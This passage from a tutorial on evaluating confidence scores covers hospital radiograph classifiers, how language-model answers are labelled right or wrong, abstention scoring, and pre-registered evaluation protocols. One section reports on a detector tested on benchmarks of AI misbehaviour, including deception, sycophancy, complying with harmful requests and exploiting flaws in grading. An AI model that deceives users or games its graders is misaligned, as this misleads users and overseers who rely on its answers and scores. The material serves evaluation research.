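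The hospital may not know the shares exactly, but it can usually tell whether wrong body parts make up one image in 1,000 or one in 20, which is enough to choose here. A developer with no particular user can't supply weights, but it can reasonably use a broad set of shifts like FD-Shifts if it reports the results separately for each shift, so that users can apply their own weights.

A test can't include changes that nobody foresaw, and only labelled cases from the place of use can reveal them. The X-ray researchers recommend using such cases to set new thresholds before a model goes into service. At Stanford, where 121 of the 720 X-rays were edema cases, a small local sample would have been enough to show that the model was missing nearly all the edema.

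## Applying these tests to language models

Labelling a local sample is straightforward when a classifier chooses from a fixed list of findings. Language models write free text, and the same right answer can take many forms, so an evaluator has to decide which answers count as wrong before testing any confidence score. Errors in these labels can make one score look better than another.

### How evaluators label free text

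Most tests use questions with a short reference answer. Some evaluators count the words that the model's answer shares with the reference. Others convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. Others use a second language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the reference.

ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the model's answer, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and F1 combines the two. Failure AUROC requires each answer to be labeled right or wrong, so evaluators count an answer as right if its F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

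Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" eight times, and the reference answer is "Canberra". The confidence score is the sequence probability, which is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each word it wrote. Every word here has a probability of 0.9, so the score depends only on the length of the answer.

| Answer | Times given | Actually right? | ROUGE-L F1 | Label | Confidence |
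| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 2 | Yes | 1 | Right | 0.90 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 2 | Yes | 0.29 | Wrong | 0.53 |
| Sydney | 2 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0.90 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 2 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0.53 |

With true labels, the failure AUROC is 0.5, because length has nothing to do with being right. With the ROUGE-L labels, two answers are right and six are wrong, which makes 12 pairs. Eight pairs are correctly ordered and four are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the failure AUROC rises to 10/12, or 0.83.

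A perfect confidence score, 1 for every answer that is actually right and 0 for the rest, would also get 0.83 with these labels, losing points because it gives the two long correct answers the same score as the two short ones. The test therefore can't distinguish a perfect score from a useless one.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would fix the labels in this example, but a ten-word answer containing "Canberra" has an F1 of 0.18 and would still be marked wrong, so the best threshold depends on how long the model's answers are.

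### Random mistakes and shared biases

Labelling mistakes do less damage when they are unrelated to the confidence score. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are independent of the score among right answers and among wrong ones, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.82 and 0.74. The better score still ranks first, but the gap is smaller, so the evaluator needs more data to detect it. A shared bias is worse because it can change the order, and collecting more data doesn't correct that.

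Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that this happens in practice. They tested eight confidence scores on four language models and four question sets, and labelled the answers using seven correctness measures. The ranking of the scores changed with the measure. Answer length, used as a confidence score, competed well with real methods when correctness was measured by word overlap or similarity of meaning, but came last when language models judged the answers.

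Four people labeled each of 450 answers to test which automatic labels to trust. The judging models agreed with these people most, and ROUGE-L recall came second when it required the whole reference to appear in the answer. Recall doesn't depend on the length of the answer, but it would accept "Canberra or Sydney" if the reference were "Canberra".

Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model to judge whether answers are correct, provided that the evaluator first checks its judgments against human labels for the same task. Their own check covers only questions with a single short answer. They also warn against using the same model both to judge answers and as part of the confidence score. A model that wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia may give that answer high confidence and then mark it as correct.

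Two other papers from 2025 examine the same kind of evaluation. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues) re-evaluates methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* covers uncertainty in generated text more broadly.

### When the reference is incomplete

Even a perfect comparison with a reference will label correct answers as wrong if the reference omits them. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested how well language models extract attackers, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on cyberattacks. The models found most of the items in the reference lists but added so many others that, on the test reports, only 6% to 34% of the items extracted by two low-cost models counted as right.

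Qian then examined 360 extracted items and weighted them to represent the full output. About 66% were things the report mentioned only as background, and 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the reference list. Only 1% had no support in the report. (Qian calls these shares of the false positives, but the percentages add up to 100 only if the items that matched the reference are included.)

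The reference listed only the main items for each attack. An analyst who wants the main vulnerability should count the 20% missing from the reference as errors, while one who wants every vulnerability involved should count them as right.

The choice of labels also affects how well calibrated a confidence score appears. One score was the share of five repeated runs in which the model extracted the same item. With the new labels, its calibration error fell in five of six groups, in one case from 0.62 to 0.38, although neither the model nor the score had changed. The new labels may also contain errors, since other language models produced them.

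### Whole answers, claims and steps

A biography with ten claims, one of them false, is a failure if the unit is the whole answer, but has an error rate of 10% if the unit is the claim. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) tested a model on conversations from the CoQA dataset, each a series of questions about a text. The model got 81% of the individual answers right, but it got every answer right in only 16% of the conversations, which averaged 13.5 questions. An AURC calculated per answer is therefore not comparable with one calculated per conversation.

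Scoring claims separately suits users who can keep part of an answer. A model's confidence score may be high for the year Amelia Earhart was born but not for the day. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split long answers into claims and replace the doubtful ones with vaguer versions, such as "born in July 1897" instead of an exact date.

They define risk as the share of claims without support on Wikipedia, and coverage as the share of the original information that remains. A claim carries more information the more it narrows down whom or what it could describe. Counting claims would treat the month and the exact date as equally informative. Making doubtful claims vaguer lowered the AURC by up to 36% compared with deleting them.

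Unlike scoring whole answers, scoring individual claims also lets a model lower its measured risk by adding trivial true claims. If two of ten claims are false, the risk is 20%, but adding ten true claims cuts it to 10% even though both errors remain. Evaluators who compare models by claim-level risk should therefore also report the number of false claims per answer.

The labels in this study could share a bias with the confidence score. A language model searched Wikipedia for evidence and counted a claim as unsupported if it found none. On 500 hand-labelled claims, its precision was 92% and its recall 91%. But models are probably less confident about obscure people, and Wikipedia has less information about them. True claims about these people could get both low confidence and a label of "wrong", which would make the score look better than it is. Comparing the labelling model's accuracy on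 hand-labelled claims about well-known and obscure people would show how serious this bias is. Another possible source of shared bias is that the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the models that wrote and scored the claims.

Mavi and colleagues asked whether an evaluator should score each step of a task or the whole response at once. Besides CoQA, they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that their model solved step by step with a calculator. The table gives some of their failure AUROCs.

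| Confidence score | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, steps | CoQA, whole | CoQA, steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model trained to spot errors | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as evaluator | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Self-certainty, based on output probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |

Scoring the steps helped every method on CoQA, where each step is a separate question with its own answer. Results were mixed on GSM8K, where the steps all lead to one final answer. Mavi and colleagues suspect that self-certainty did badly there because the calculator's responses distorted the model's output probabilities.

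The failure AUROC can again rank the wrong method first for a user with a fixed requirement. On whole GSM8K solutions, GPT-4.1-mini had the highest AUROC, 0.880. But it gave its highest confidence to 19% of the wrong solutions, so it could catch at most 81% of them without flagging everything. The trained model is the better choice for a user who must catch 90% of the wrong solutions. Its AUROC was lower, 0.843, but it could catch that many with false alarms on 44% of the correct solutions.

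Mavi and colleagues propose flagging a whole response using the minimum of its step scores. This works if a high score means that a step is probably right, but the paper defines the score as the probability of an error, for which the maximum would be correct. Even with scores for correctness, the minimum can rank responses of different lengths wrongly. Suppose each step in a ten-step solution is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The whole solution is then right about 60% of the time. A three-step solution with two certain steps and one at 0.90 is right 90% of the time, yet its minimum is lower (0.90 against 0.95). Multiplying the probabilities would rank the two correctly.

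### A flawed step and a wrong final answer

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Mavi and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer in 60 of 879 GSM8K solutions. In one, the model invented two people's ages, but the question asked only for their sum, which was correct. These solutions would satisfy a user who needs the answer but not a teacher checking the method. When Mavi and colleagues labeled solutions by whether the final answer was correct, step scoring did slightly worse and whole-response scoring did better.

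Conversely, a monitor can find an error but be unable to tell whether it will do any harm. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal values, to recognise the problems with a planted error. They tested four small language models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning before its answer.

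For each model, the probe's AUROC for detecting the planted error was above 0.98. Among the problems with a planted error, its AUROC for predicting whether the error spoiled the final answer was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. Like the outlier label for images, the planted-error label describes the model's input rather than what the model did with it. A probe that gives the same high score to every problem with a planted error can detect the errors perfectly without predicting which ones will spoil the final answer.

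This is good evidence that finding an error and predicting its effect need separate tests, but the probe may still help catch wrong answers. Goel and colleagues counted a final answer as spoiled only if it was wrong with the planted error and right without it, so their comparison group also includes problems that the model got wrong either way. There must be many of these, because without extended reasoning the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even with no planted error. Few answers could therefore be spoiled, which makes each of these AUROCs imprecise. The similar results across models make a strong relationship unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

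The probe is still useful for finding corrupted entries in an automated system's working notes. Anyone who wants to use it to stop wrong answers from reaching a customer should test it on all final answers, each labelled right or wrong.

### Declining to answer

A language model can also reply "I don't know", but common ways of scoring a test discourage this. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with certainty, all correctly, and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If only right answers earn points, the model scores 60 if it replies "I don't know" to those 40 and 68 on average if it guesses. Guessing also adds 32 wrong answers on average, but these lose no points, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to encourage it.

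An evaluator can change this by stating a confidence target t in the prompt, deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and giving zero points for declining to answer. The model should then answer only when its probability of being right is greater than t, according to the answering rule from *UtilityBench* with no penalty for refusing. At a target of 75%, each error loses three points, and the guessing strategy's score falls from 68 to −28. At a target of 10%, each error loses only 1/9 of a point, so guessing earns about 64 points and is again better than declining. Testing the same model at several targets shows whether it adjusts its answers to the penalty for errors, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

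A model may also need to decline a question because it has no answer, and confidence scores can miss such questions. For example, if a model gives the same invented answer every time to a question with a false premise, a score based on agreement between runs will be high.

Testing a confidence score on answerable and unanswerable questions together can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model answers 100 answerable questions, 60 of them correctly, and 100 unanswerable ones, on which any answer is wrong. One score ranks every unanswerable question below the answerable ones but gives all answerable ones the same confidence. Each right answer then outranks 100 wrong ones and ties with 40. Ties count as half, so the failure AUROC is 120/140, or 0.86, but on the answerable questions alone it is 0.5. Another score perfectly separates right from wrong answers on answerable questions but gives unanswerable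 ones the same high confidence as right answers. Its failure AUROC on all 200 questions is only 0.64. The evaluator should report the failure AUROC on answerable questions separately from how well the score distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

Labelling whether a model should have declined can also be hard. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, used 150 responses to AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of questions that models should decline to answer. According to the benchmark's judge, the model wrongly answered in 146 cases. Guo and colleagues also compared two language models as judges, giving both the same official instructions. The judges' agreement was κ = 0.05, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

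This figure doesn't show how often the judges disagreed. Two judges who each flagged 97% of responses at random would agree on 94% of them and still have a κ of about 0. However often the real judges disagreed, four responses without a failure are too few for a useful AUROC, and Guo and colleagues left the benchmark out of their overall results.

### A detector that was most confident when it was wrong

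Guo and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They asked it whether the responses of other language models showed any of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as complying with harmful requests or telling users what they want to hear. On the 31 benchmarks where they could ask a general yes-or-no question, Jev's median AUROC for detecting the misbehaviour was 0.886.

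A company that uses such a detector also needs to know which of the detector's verdicts to trust. This test treats Jev's own verdicts as the predictions and sets the failure label to 1 when a verdict disagrees with the benchmark. The confidence score is higher the further Jev's probability is from 0.5. Its failure AUROC differed greatly between kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Failure AUROC of Jev's confidence |
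| --- | --- |
| Exploiting flaws in how the model is graded | 0.878 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.846 |
| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

On social bias, confident verdicts were wrong more often than doubtful ones, and every verdict in the most confident tenth was wrong. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the question and the label. The benchmarks compare a model's outputs for two versions of a request that differ in gender or race, and the label records whether the outputs differ in a way that fits a stereotype. The general question didn't describe that label. About 90% of the cases were labeled biased, but the average probability Jev assigned to bias was only 35%.

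One of the four social bias benchmarks shows how confidence can be inverted. All 60 of its cases are labeled "biased", and Jev flagged none of them at a threshold of 0.5. Its confidence in a verdict rose as its probability of bias fell, but every verdict was wrong. In another of the four, the instructions to the model force a difference between the two outputs, so the label may be a poor measure of the model's bias. Reversing the confidence score would raise the AUROC on these benchmarks, but only by fitting the score to a doubtful label. The evaluator should first decide what counts as bias and then rewrite the question or the label to match.

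A benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, had a similar problem. Its labels recorded whether the model's answer was wrong, but the model got 44 of 50 questions wrong even when the user had expressed no opinion. Giving Jev the true answers raised its AUROC from 0.540 to 0.941. Guo and colleagues then relabelled the responses by whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion. With the new labels, giving Jev the true answers lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288. Only 15 of the 150 responses had moved this way, so the exact values are uncertain, but the earlier improvement clearly came from judging correctness, not from detecting sycophancy.

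Combining benchmarks can also hide poor calibration. Jev's expected calibration error was 0.047 with all benchmarks combined, but the median across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have had a median of about 0.074, because the samples were small. In the combined data, probabilities that were too low on some benchmarks offset those that were too high on others. This matters to a company that uses Jev only to catch harmful replies, because it needs the probabilities to be calibrated on that task.

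A few local labels can help set the threshold. When Guo and colleagues chose it using ten labelled cases from each benchmark, the median F1 rose from 0.706 to 0.793. But on the eight benchmarks whose labels they considered validated, this lowered F1 by 0.025. Most of the gain came from four benchmarks that label responses by fixed rules, which nobody had checked against human judgement.

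## Writing and running an evaluation protocol

Evaluators should decide whether to count those four unchecked benchmarks before running a test, because afterwards they will be tempted to pick the answer that makes the result look better. A protocol records such choices in advance, starting with the purpose of the score.

### A purpose statement for one hospital

Suppose a hospital's classifier labels each of 10,000 chest radiographs a month "normal", "routine abnormality" or "urgent abnormality". Radiologists have time to check 1,000 of them. The hospital wants a confidence score for choosing those 1,000 so that as few wrong labels as possible go out unchecked.

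| What to settle | The hospital's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Which radiographs a radiologist re-reads before the treating doctor sees the label |
| Unit judged | One radiograph |
| Definition of failure | The label differs from the one that two radiologists agree on; a third decides if they disagree |
| Costs or capacity | 1,000 re-reads a month; calling an urgent case "normal" is the worst error |
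| May the classifier change? | No, the regulator approved this version |
| Expected shifts | A second hospital with other scanners joins next year; staff sometimes submit the wrong body part |
| Coverage that matters | 90%, or between 85% and 95% when staffing varies |

Each answer affects the result. The hospital judges whole radiographs because a radiologist re-reads the whole image. Dropping the radiographs on which two radiologists disagree would take less work than using a third reader, but those are probably the ones the classifier gets wrong most often.

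The hospital sets its threshold at the tenth percentile of past scores. If it uses 1,000 past scores, the number of re-reads in a month will usually fall between about 800 and 1,200, even if the patient population stays the same. With 10,000 past scores, the range narrows to about 920 to 1,080. Setting this threshold requires no labels, so the hospital can use all of last month's scores.

The main metric is the selective risk at 90% coverage. Suppose the classifier mislabels 8% of radiographs, or 800 a month. If radiologists re-read 1,000 at random, about 720 wrong labels go out unchecked. Using a confidence score with a selective risk of 3% to choose the 1,000 reduces that to 270.

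### From the use to the test

The table gives a starting point for each of the uses in the opening section.

| Use | Label | Main metric | Supporting metrics | Test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding doubtful predictions | Failure | Average cost per case at the chosen threshold | Coverage, selective risk | Familiar cases and expected shifts |
| Sending a fixed number of cases to a reviewer | Failure | Selective risk at the coverage the reviewer's time allows | Risk at nearby coverages, number of referrals | Recent cases, and cases from any new site |
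| Keeping errors under a limit | Failure | Coverage within the limit | Upper bound on the risk, risk under shift | One sample to set the threshold and another to test it |
| Showing a user the chance of error | Failure | Brier score for right or wrong | ECE overall and by group, failure AUROC | Cases for which users will see the number |
| Rejecting unfamiliar inputs | Outlier, as defined by the approved use | Share of outliers accepted at a fixed rate of false alarms | Outlier AUROC | Ordinary inputs and realistic examples of excluded ones |
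| Comparing scoring functions | Failure | AUGRC, or failure AUROC if the predictions are fixed | Accuracy, risk at a few coverages | Several data sets, with separate results for each shift |

If nobody can quantify the harm from errors and abstentions, the first row needs a substitute metric, such as the generalized risk at the chosen coverage.

Supporting metrics should add information. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) warns against reporting closely related metrics together, and mentions three competitions that based their final rankings on two metrics that were identical under different names. When the predictions are fixed, AUGRC and failure AUROC rank confidence scores identically, so a new score that wins on both has no more support than if it had been tested on one.

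### Metrics Reloaded

The *Metrics Reloaded* framework (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers a more systematic way to choose metrics for biomedical image analysis. The user first writes a "problem fingerprint", a list of the problem's properties that affect the choice of metric. These include which errors are worse than others, how common each class is, how reliable the reference labels are, and whether several images come from the same patient. The user then follows a decision tree from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. The framework also includes guidance on applying those metrics to the data.

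For a classifier that labels whole images, the tree has four steps:

1. If a rule turns the classifier's outputs into a label, choose a metric that covers all classes at once. When some confusions are worse than others, this is usually the expected cost, which weights each kind of error.
2. Add a metric for each class, since an overall figure can hide poor results on one of them.
3. Add a metric that covers many thresholds, by default the ordinary AUROC.
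4. If the user has asked for calibration, add a calibration metric.

For the hospital, the first two steps lead to the expected cost and to separate results for urgent cases. These are good measures of the classifier, but none of the four steps concerns withholding a prediction. The framework still applies to a confidence score if the two classes are "right" and "wrong" predictions. The third step then leads to the failure AUROC, which compares scores fairly for this hospital because its classifier is fixed. The fourth step applies directly when a user will read the score as a probability.

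A consortium of 73 experts developed the framework through workshops and repeated surveys, with more than 75% agreement on every part. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for measuring whether one set of metrics is better than another, so the recommendations rest on expert judgement, outside feedback and worked examples. That is still a better basis than common practice, since Reinke and colleagues report that the organisers of a quarter of biomedical image competitions between 2018 and 2022 justified their metrics by how common they were, and more than half gave no justification.

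### Baselines and a second hospital

The hospital needs two reference points that involve no new method: re-reading cases at random, which shows what the radiologists would achieve without a score, and the softmax baseline. It then adds the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance and ConfidNet, following Jaeger and colleagues' recommendation to include candidates from different research fields. All of these can leave the approved classifier's labels unchanged, and so can Monte Carlo dropout if the hospital uses it only to score the existing labels.

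The test set has 4,000 recent radiographs from the hospital and 2,000 from the one that joins next year, none used for training or tuning. It also includes a small set of radiographs of the wrong body part. The same radiologists label the images from both hospitals, so that a difference in results between the hospitals can't come from different labelling, as it may have in the chest X-ray study described earlier. The hospital reports the results for each hospital separately, along with how many urgent cases each score lets through as "normal".

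At the second hospital, the evaluator tests both the home threshold, to show what would happen if nobody adjusted the system, and the tenth percentile of the new hospital's scores. Qian, who studied language models that extract facts from reports on cyberattacks, found that confidence still ranked the extracted items usefully on a newer set of reports, but fixed thresholds did not transfer. Resetting them to percentiles of the new scores, which required no new labels, largely solved this for attack techniques, but differences remained for attackers and software vulnerabilities.

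### If the doctor sees a probability

Suppose the hospital now wants to show the treating doctor the probability that each label is wrong. The definition of failure stays the same, but the hospital has to convert the score into a probability, for example by Platt scaling. This requires labelled radiographs from outside the test set.

The main metric becomes the Brier score, computed on whether each prediction is right or wrong. A new baseline shows the overall error rate, 8%, beside every radiograph. Its Brier score is 0.08 · 0.92, or 0.074, and a confidence score must achieve a lower value to be worth showing. The softmax baseline remains, converted in the same way as the other scores.

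The ECE should be calculated separately for each of the three labels, since the doctor sees the probability and the label together. Risk at 90% coverage no longer matters if every radiograph gets a probability. If radiologists continue to re-read 1,000 radiographs and the doctor sees probabilities only for the rest, the test should exclude those 1,000.

The second hospital also has more work to do than before, because checking or refitting probabilities requires labels, while setting a percentile threshold requires only scores. At an error rate of 8%, 500 local radiographs would contain only about 40 errors, enough to reveal a large overall bias but not to check each label.

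### Rounding and ties

Limited numerical precision can make the softmax baseline perform worse. Jaeger and colleagues noticed this when they stored raw outputs with 16 bits per number instead of the usual 32 to save disk space, and the baseline ranked predictions much worse. They then found that 32 bits could also be too few.

When one raw output is far above the others, its softmax probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. With two classes and 32-bit precision, this happens once the gap between the outputs exceeds about 17. Predictions with gaps of 18 and 30 get the same score, although the second is much more confident. The table shows the effect on a vision transformer that classified 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. AURC is multiplied by 1,000.

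| Bits per number | Gap at which two-class softmax rounds to 1 | Predictions affected | Failure AUROC | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | About 8 | 92.2% | 69.3% | 7.61 |
| 32 | About 17 | 81.8% | 85.9% | 3.48 |
| 64 | About 37 | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.95 |

The Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48 on the same test images. At the usual 32 bits, it would have looked far better than the softmax baseline, even though the baseline was better. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was less confident, and going from 32 to 64 bits made almost no difference.

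Jaeger and colleagues recommend either converting the raw outputs to 64-bit precision or dividing them by a temperature before applying the softmax. The raw outputs also have to be saved with enough precision, because converting them later can't restore lost digits.

Rounding at the top of the ranking matters less to the hospital because it re-reads the bottom tenth. If 82% of predictions are tied at 1, the remaining 18% keep their order, so the risk at 90% coverage doesn't change. But with 92% tied, the threshold for 90% coverage falls inside the tie, and which of the tied radiographs a radiologist sees depends on chance or file order.

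Ties also caused wrong results in older AURC code. One program, by Geifman and colleagues, treated tied cases as if they had an order. Suppose ten predictions all have the same score and three are wrong. No threshold can separate them, so the AURC should equal the error rate, 0.3. Adding them one at a time in file order gives 0.065 if the errors come last and 0.629 if they come first.

Another program, by Corbière and colleagues, had no endpoint at zero coverage, which favoured scores with large ties at the top. Suppose half of all cases share the highest score, and 4% of those are wrong. The lowest coverage above zero is then 0.5, and the older code treated the risk below that point as zero. Jaeger and colleagues instead extend the 4% risk down to zero coverage, which adds 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.02 to the AURC.

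### Tuning

Developers should choose a method's settings with the metric they will report. Traub and colleagues used validation data to choose some settings twice, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. They compared 13 scores by AURC on wildlife images from new cameras. The entropy of a classifier trained with Deep Gamblers ranked fourth when the settings were chosen by AURC, but tenth when they were chosen by AUGRC. The settings of some other scores also changed, so its own tuning may not explain the whole drop.

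The hospital should therefore tune its candidates on risk at 90% coverage. But at a selective risk of 3%, a validation set of 1,000 radiographs would contain only about 27 silent failures, give or take about five from sample to sample, so small differences between settings would be mostly noise. Averaging the risk between 85% and 95% coverage reduces this noise a little, but adding validation cases reduces it more.

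A baseline needs as much tuning as the methods it is compared with. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues tried seven values of the main setting of Deep Gamblers and also chose whether to use dropout, for a total of up to 14 versions. For the softmax baseline, they chose only whether to use dropout. Selecting on validation data keeps the selection from biasing the test results, but a set of 14 versions is still more likely to include a good one than a set of two. An evaluator can give each method the same number of trials or the same computing time, and can use some of the softmax baseline's share to try different temperatures.

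### Differences due to chance

Results vary with the choice of test cases and with random steps in training. Repeating the training shows the second kind of variation. The hospital's classifier is fixed, but ConfidNet's confidence network still has to be trained, so the hospital should train it at least five times. It should report the range of results as well as the average, because it will use only one trained network, whose results may differ from the average.

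Evaluators often use the bootstrap to measure variation between test cases. They repeatedly draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and recalculate the results each time. If some patients have several radiographs, the hospital should draw patients instead of radiographs, because images of the same patient tend to be right or wrong together.

Traub and colleagues drew 500 such samples, ranked the 13 scores in each, and averaged the ranks. They then tested each score against every other, which took 156 one-sided tests per metric and data set. To account for the number of tests, they applied the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/156, the next with 0.05/155, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Even with this correction, a small advantage can look certain with 500 resamples, as noted earlier.

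Average ranks can also mislead. Suppose score A ranks one place above score B in eight of ten samples and five places below it in the other two. A usually ranks higher, but its average rank is worse by 0.2. Traub and colleagues found a few such cases and advise caution when using rankings to pick a single best score.

The hospital can count silent failures instead of using ranks. Suppose the softmax baseline accepts 45 errors that ConfidNet rejects, while ConfidNet accepts 27 that the baseline rejects. ConfidNet then accepts 18 fewer errors among 3,600 accepted radiographs, a difference of half a percentage point. The standard error of the difference in counts is about √(45 + 27), or 8.5, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 35 fewer errors, so ConfidNet appears to be better.

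But the hospital is comparing four candidates (the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance, ConfidNet and dropout-based confidence) with the baseline. Even if none of them differed from the baseline, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false finding 19% of the time. The p-value for ConfidNet is about 0.03. Even if that is the smallest of the four, the Holm correction requires it to be at most 0.0125, so the test does not establish an advantage. If the hospital had named ConfidNet in advance as its only main comparison, no correction would have been necessary.

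### Fixing the acceptance criteria in advance

Qian registered two thresholds before evaluating the language models. The share of correct items had to be at least 0.10 higher among the 30% of extracted items with the highest confidence than among all items. Agreement between the annotators had to reach κ = 0.7. The protocol also required the paper to report any missed threshold as a negative result.

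The main confidence score, agreement between repeated runs, met the first mark in all six combinations of model and item type on the test reports. On the training reports, it met the mark in four of the six and missed it for vulnerabilities with both models, where the gains were 0.063 and 0.055.

It was less clear whether the study met the second mark. Annotator agreement was 0.68 with all three answer options, which misses the mark, and 0.79 without the borderline items, which meets it. Qian reports both figures and describes the mark as applying without borderline items. A protocol should state such exclusions as precisely as the number, because here the exclusion determines whether the study met the mark.

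The required gain of 0.10 for confidence scores may also have been impossible to meet in some cases. If only 3% of all items are correct, even a perfect score can raise the share of correct items in the top 30% to no more than 0.03/0.3, or 10%, a gain of 0.07. The lowest precision the paper gives across both sets of reports is 3%, probably for vulnerabilities in the training reports. If so, the gains of 0.063 and 0.055 were close to the maximum. On the test reports, the score passed for vulnerabilities, but more than 80% of the items in the top group were still wrong. Reaching a fixed gain of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence that an analyst could rely on those items.

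The hospital can avoid both problems by deriving its pass marks from the decision and checking that a perfect confidence score could meet them. It might require a selective risk of at most 3.5% at its own site and 4.5% at the second hospital, with the whole 95% interval below the limit. If the classifier's error rate is 8%, a perfect score would place every error among the 1,000 re-read radiographs, so the limits are attainable. If the error rate is 15%, even a perfect score would leave 500 errors among the 9,000 accepted radiographs, or 5.6%, so the hospital would need a better classifier or more radiologists.

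The sample size also affects whether a score passes. A measured risk of 3% on 3,600 accepted radiographs has a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 3.6%, and the upper end is just above the home limit. The hospital can calculate this before the test and either label more radiographs or accept that only a score with a measured risk of about 2.9% or less will pass. It should also write down what it will do if no candidate passes or if none beats the softmax baseline. If none beats the baseline, the hospital would use the baseline, provided it meets the limits.
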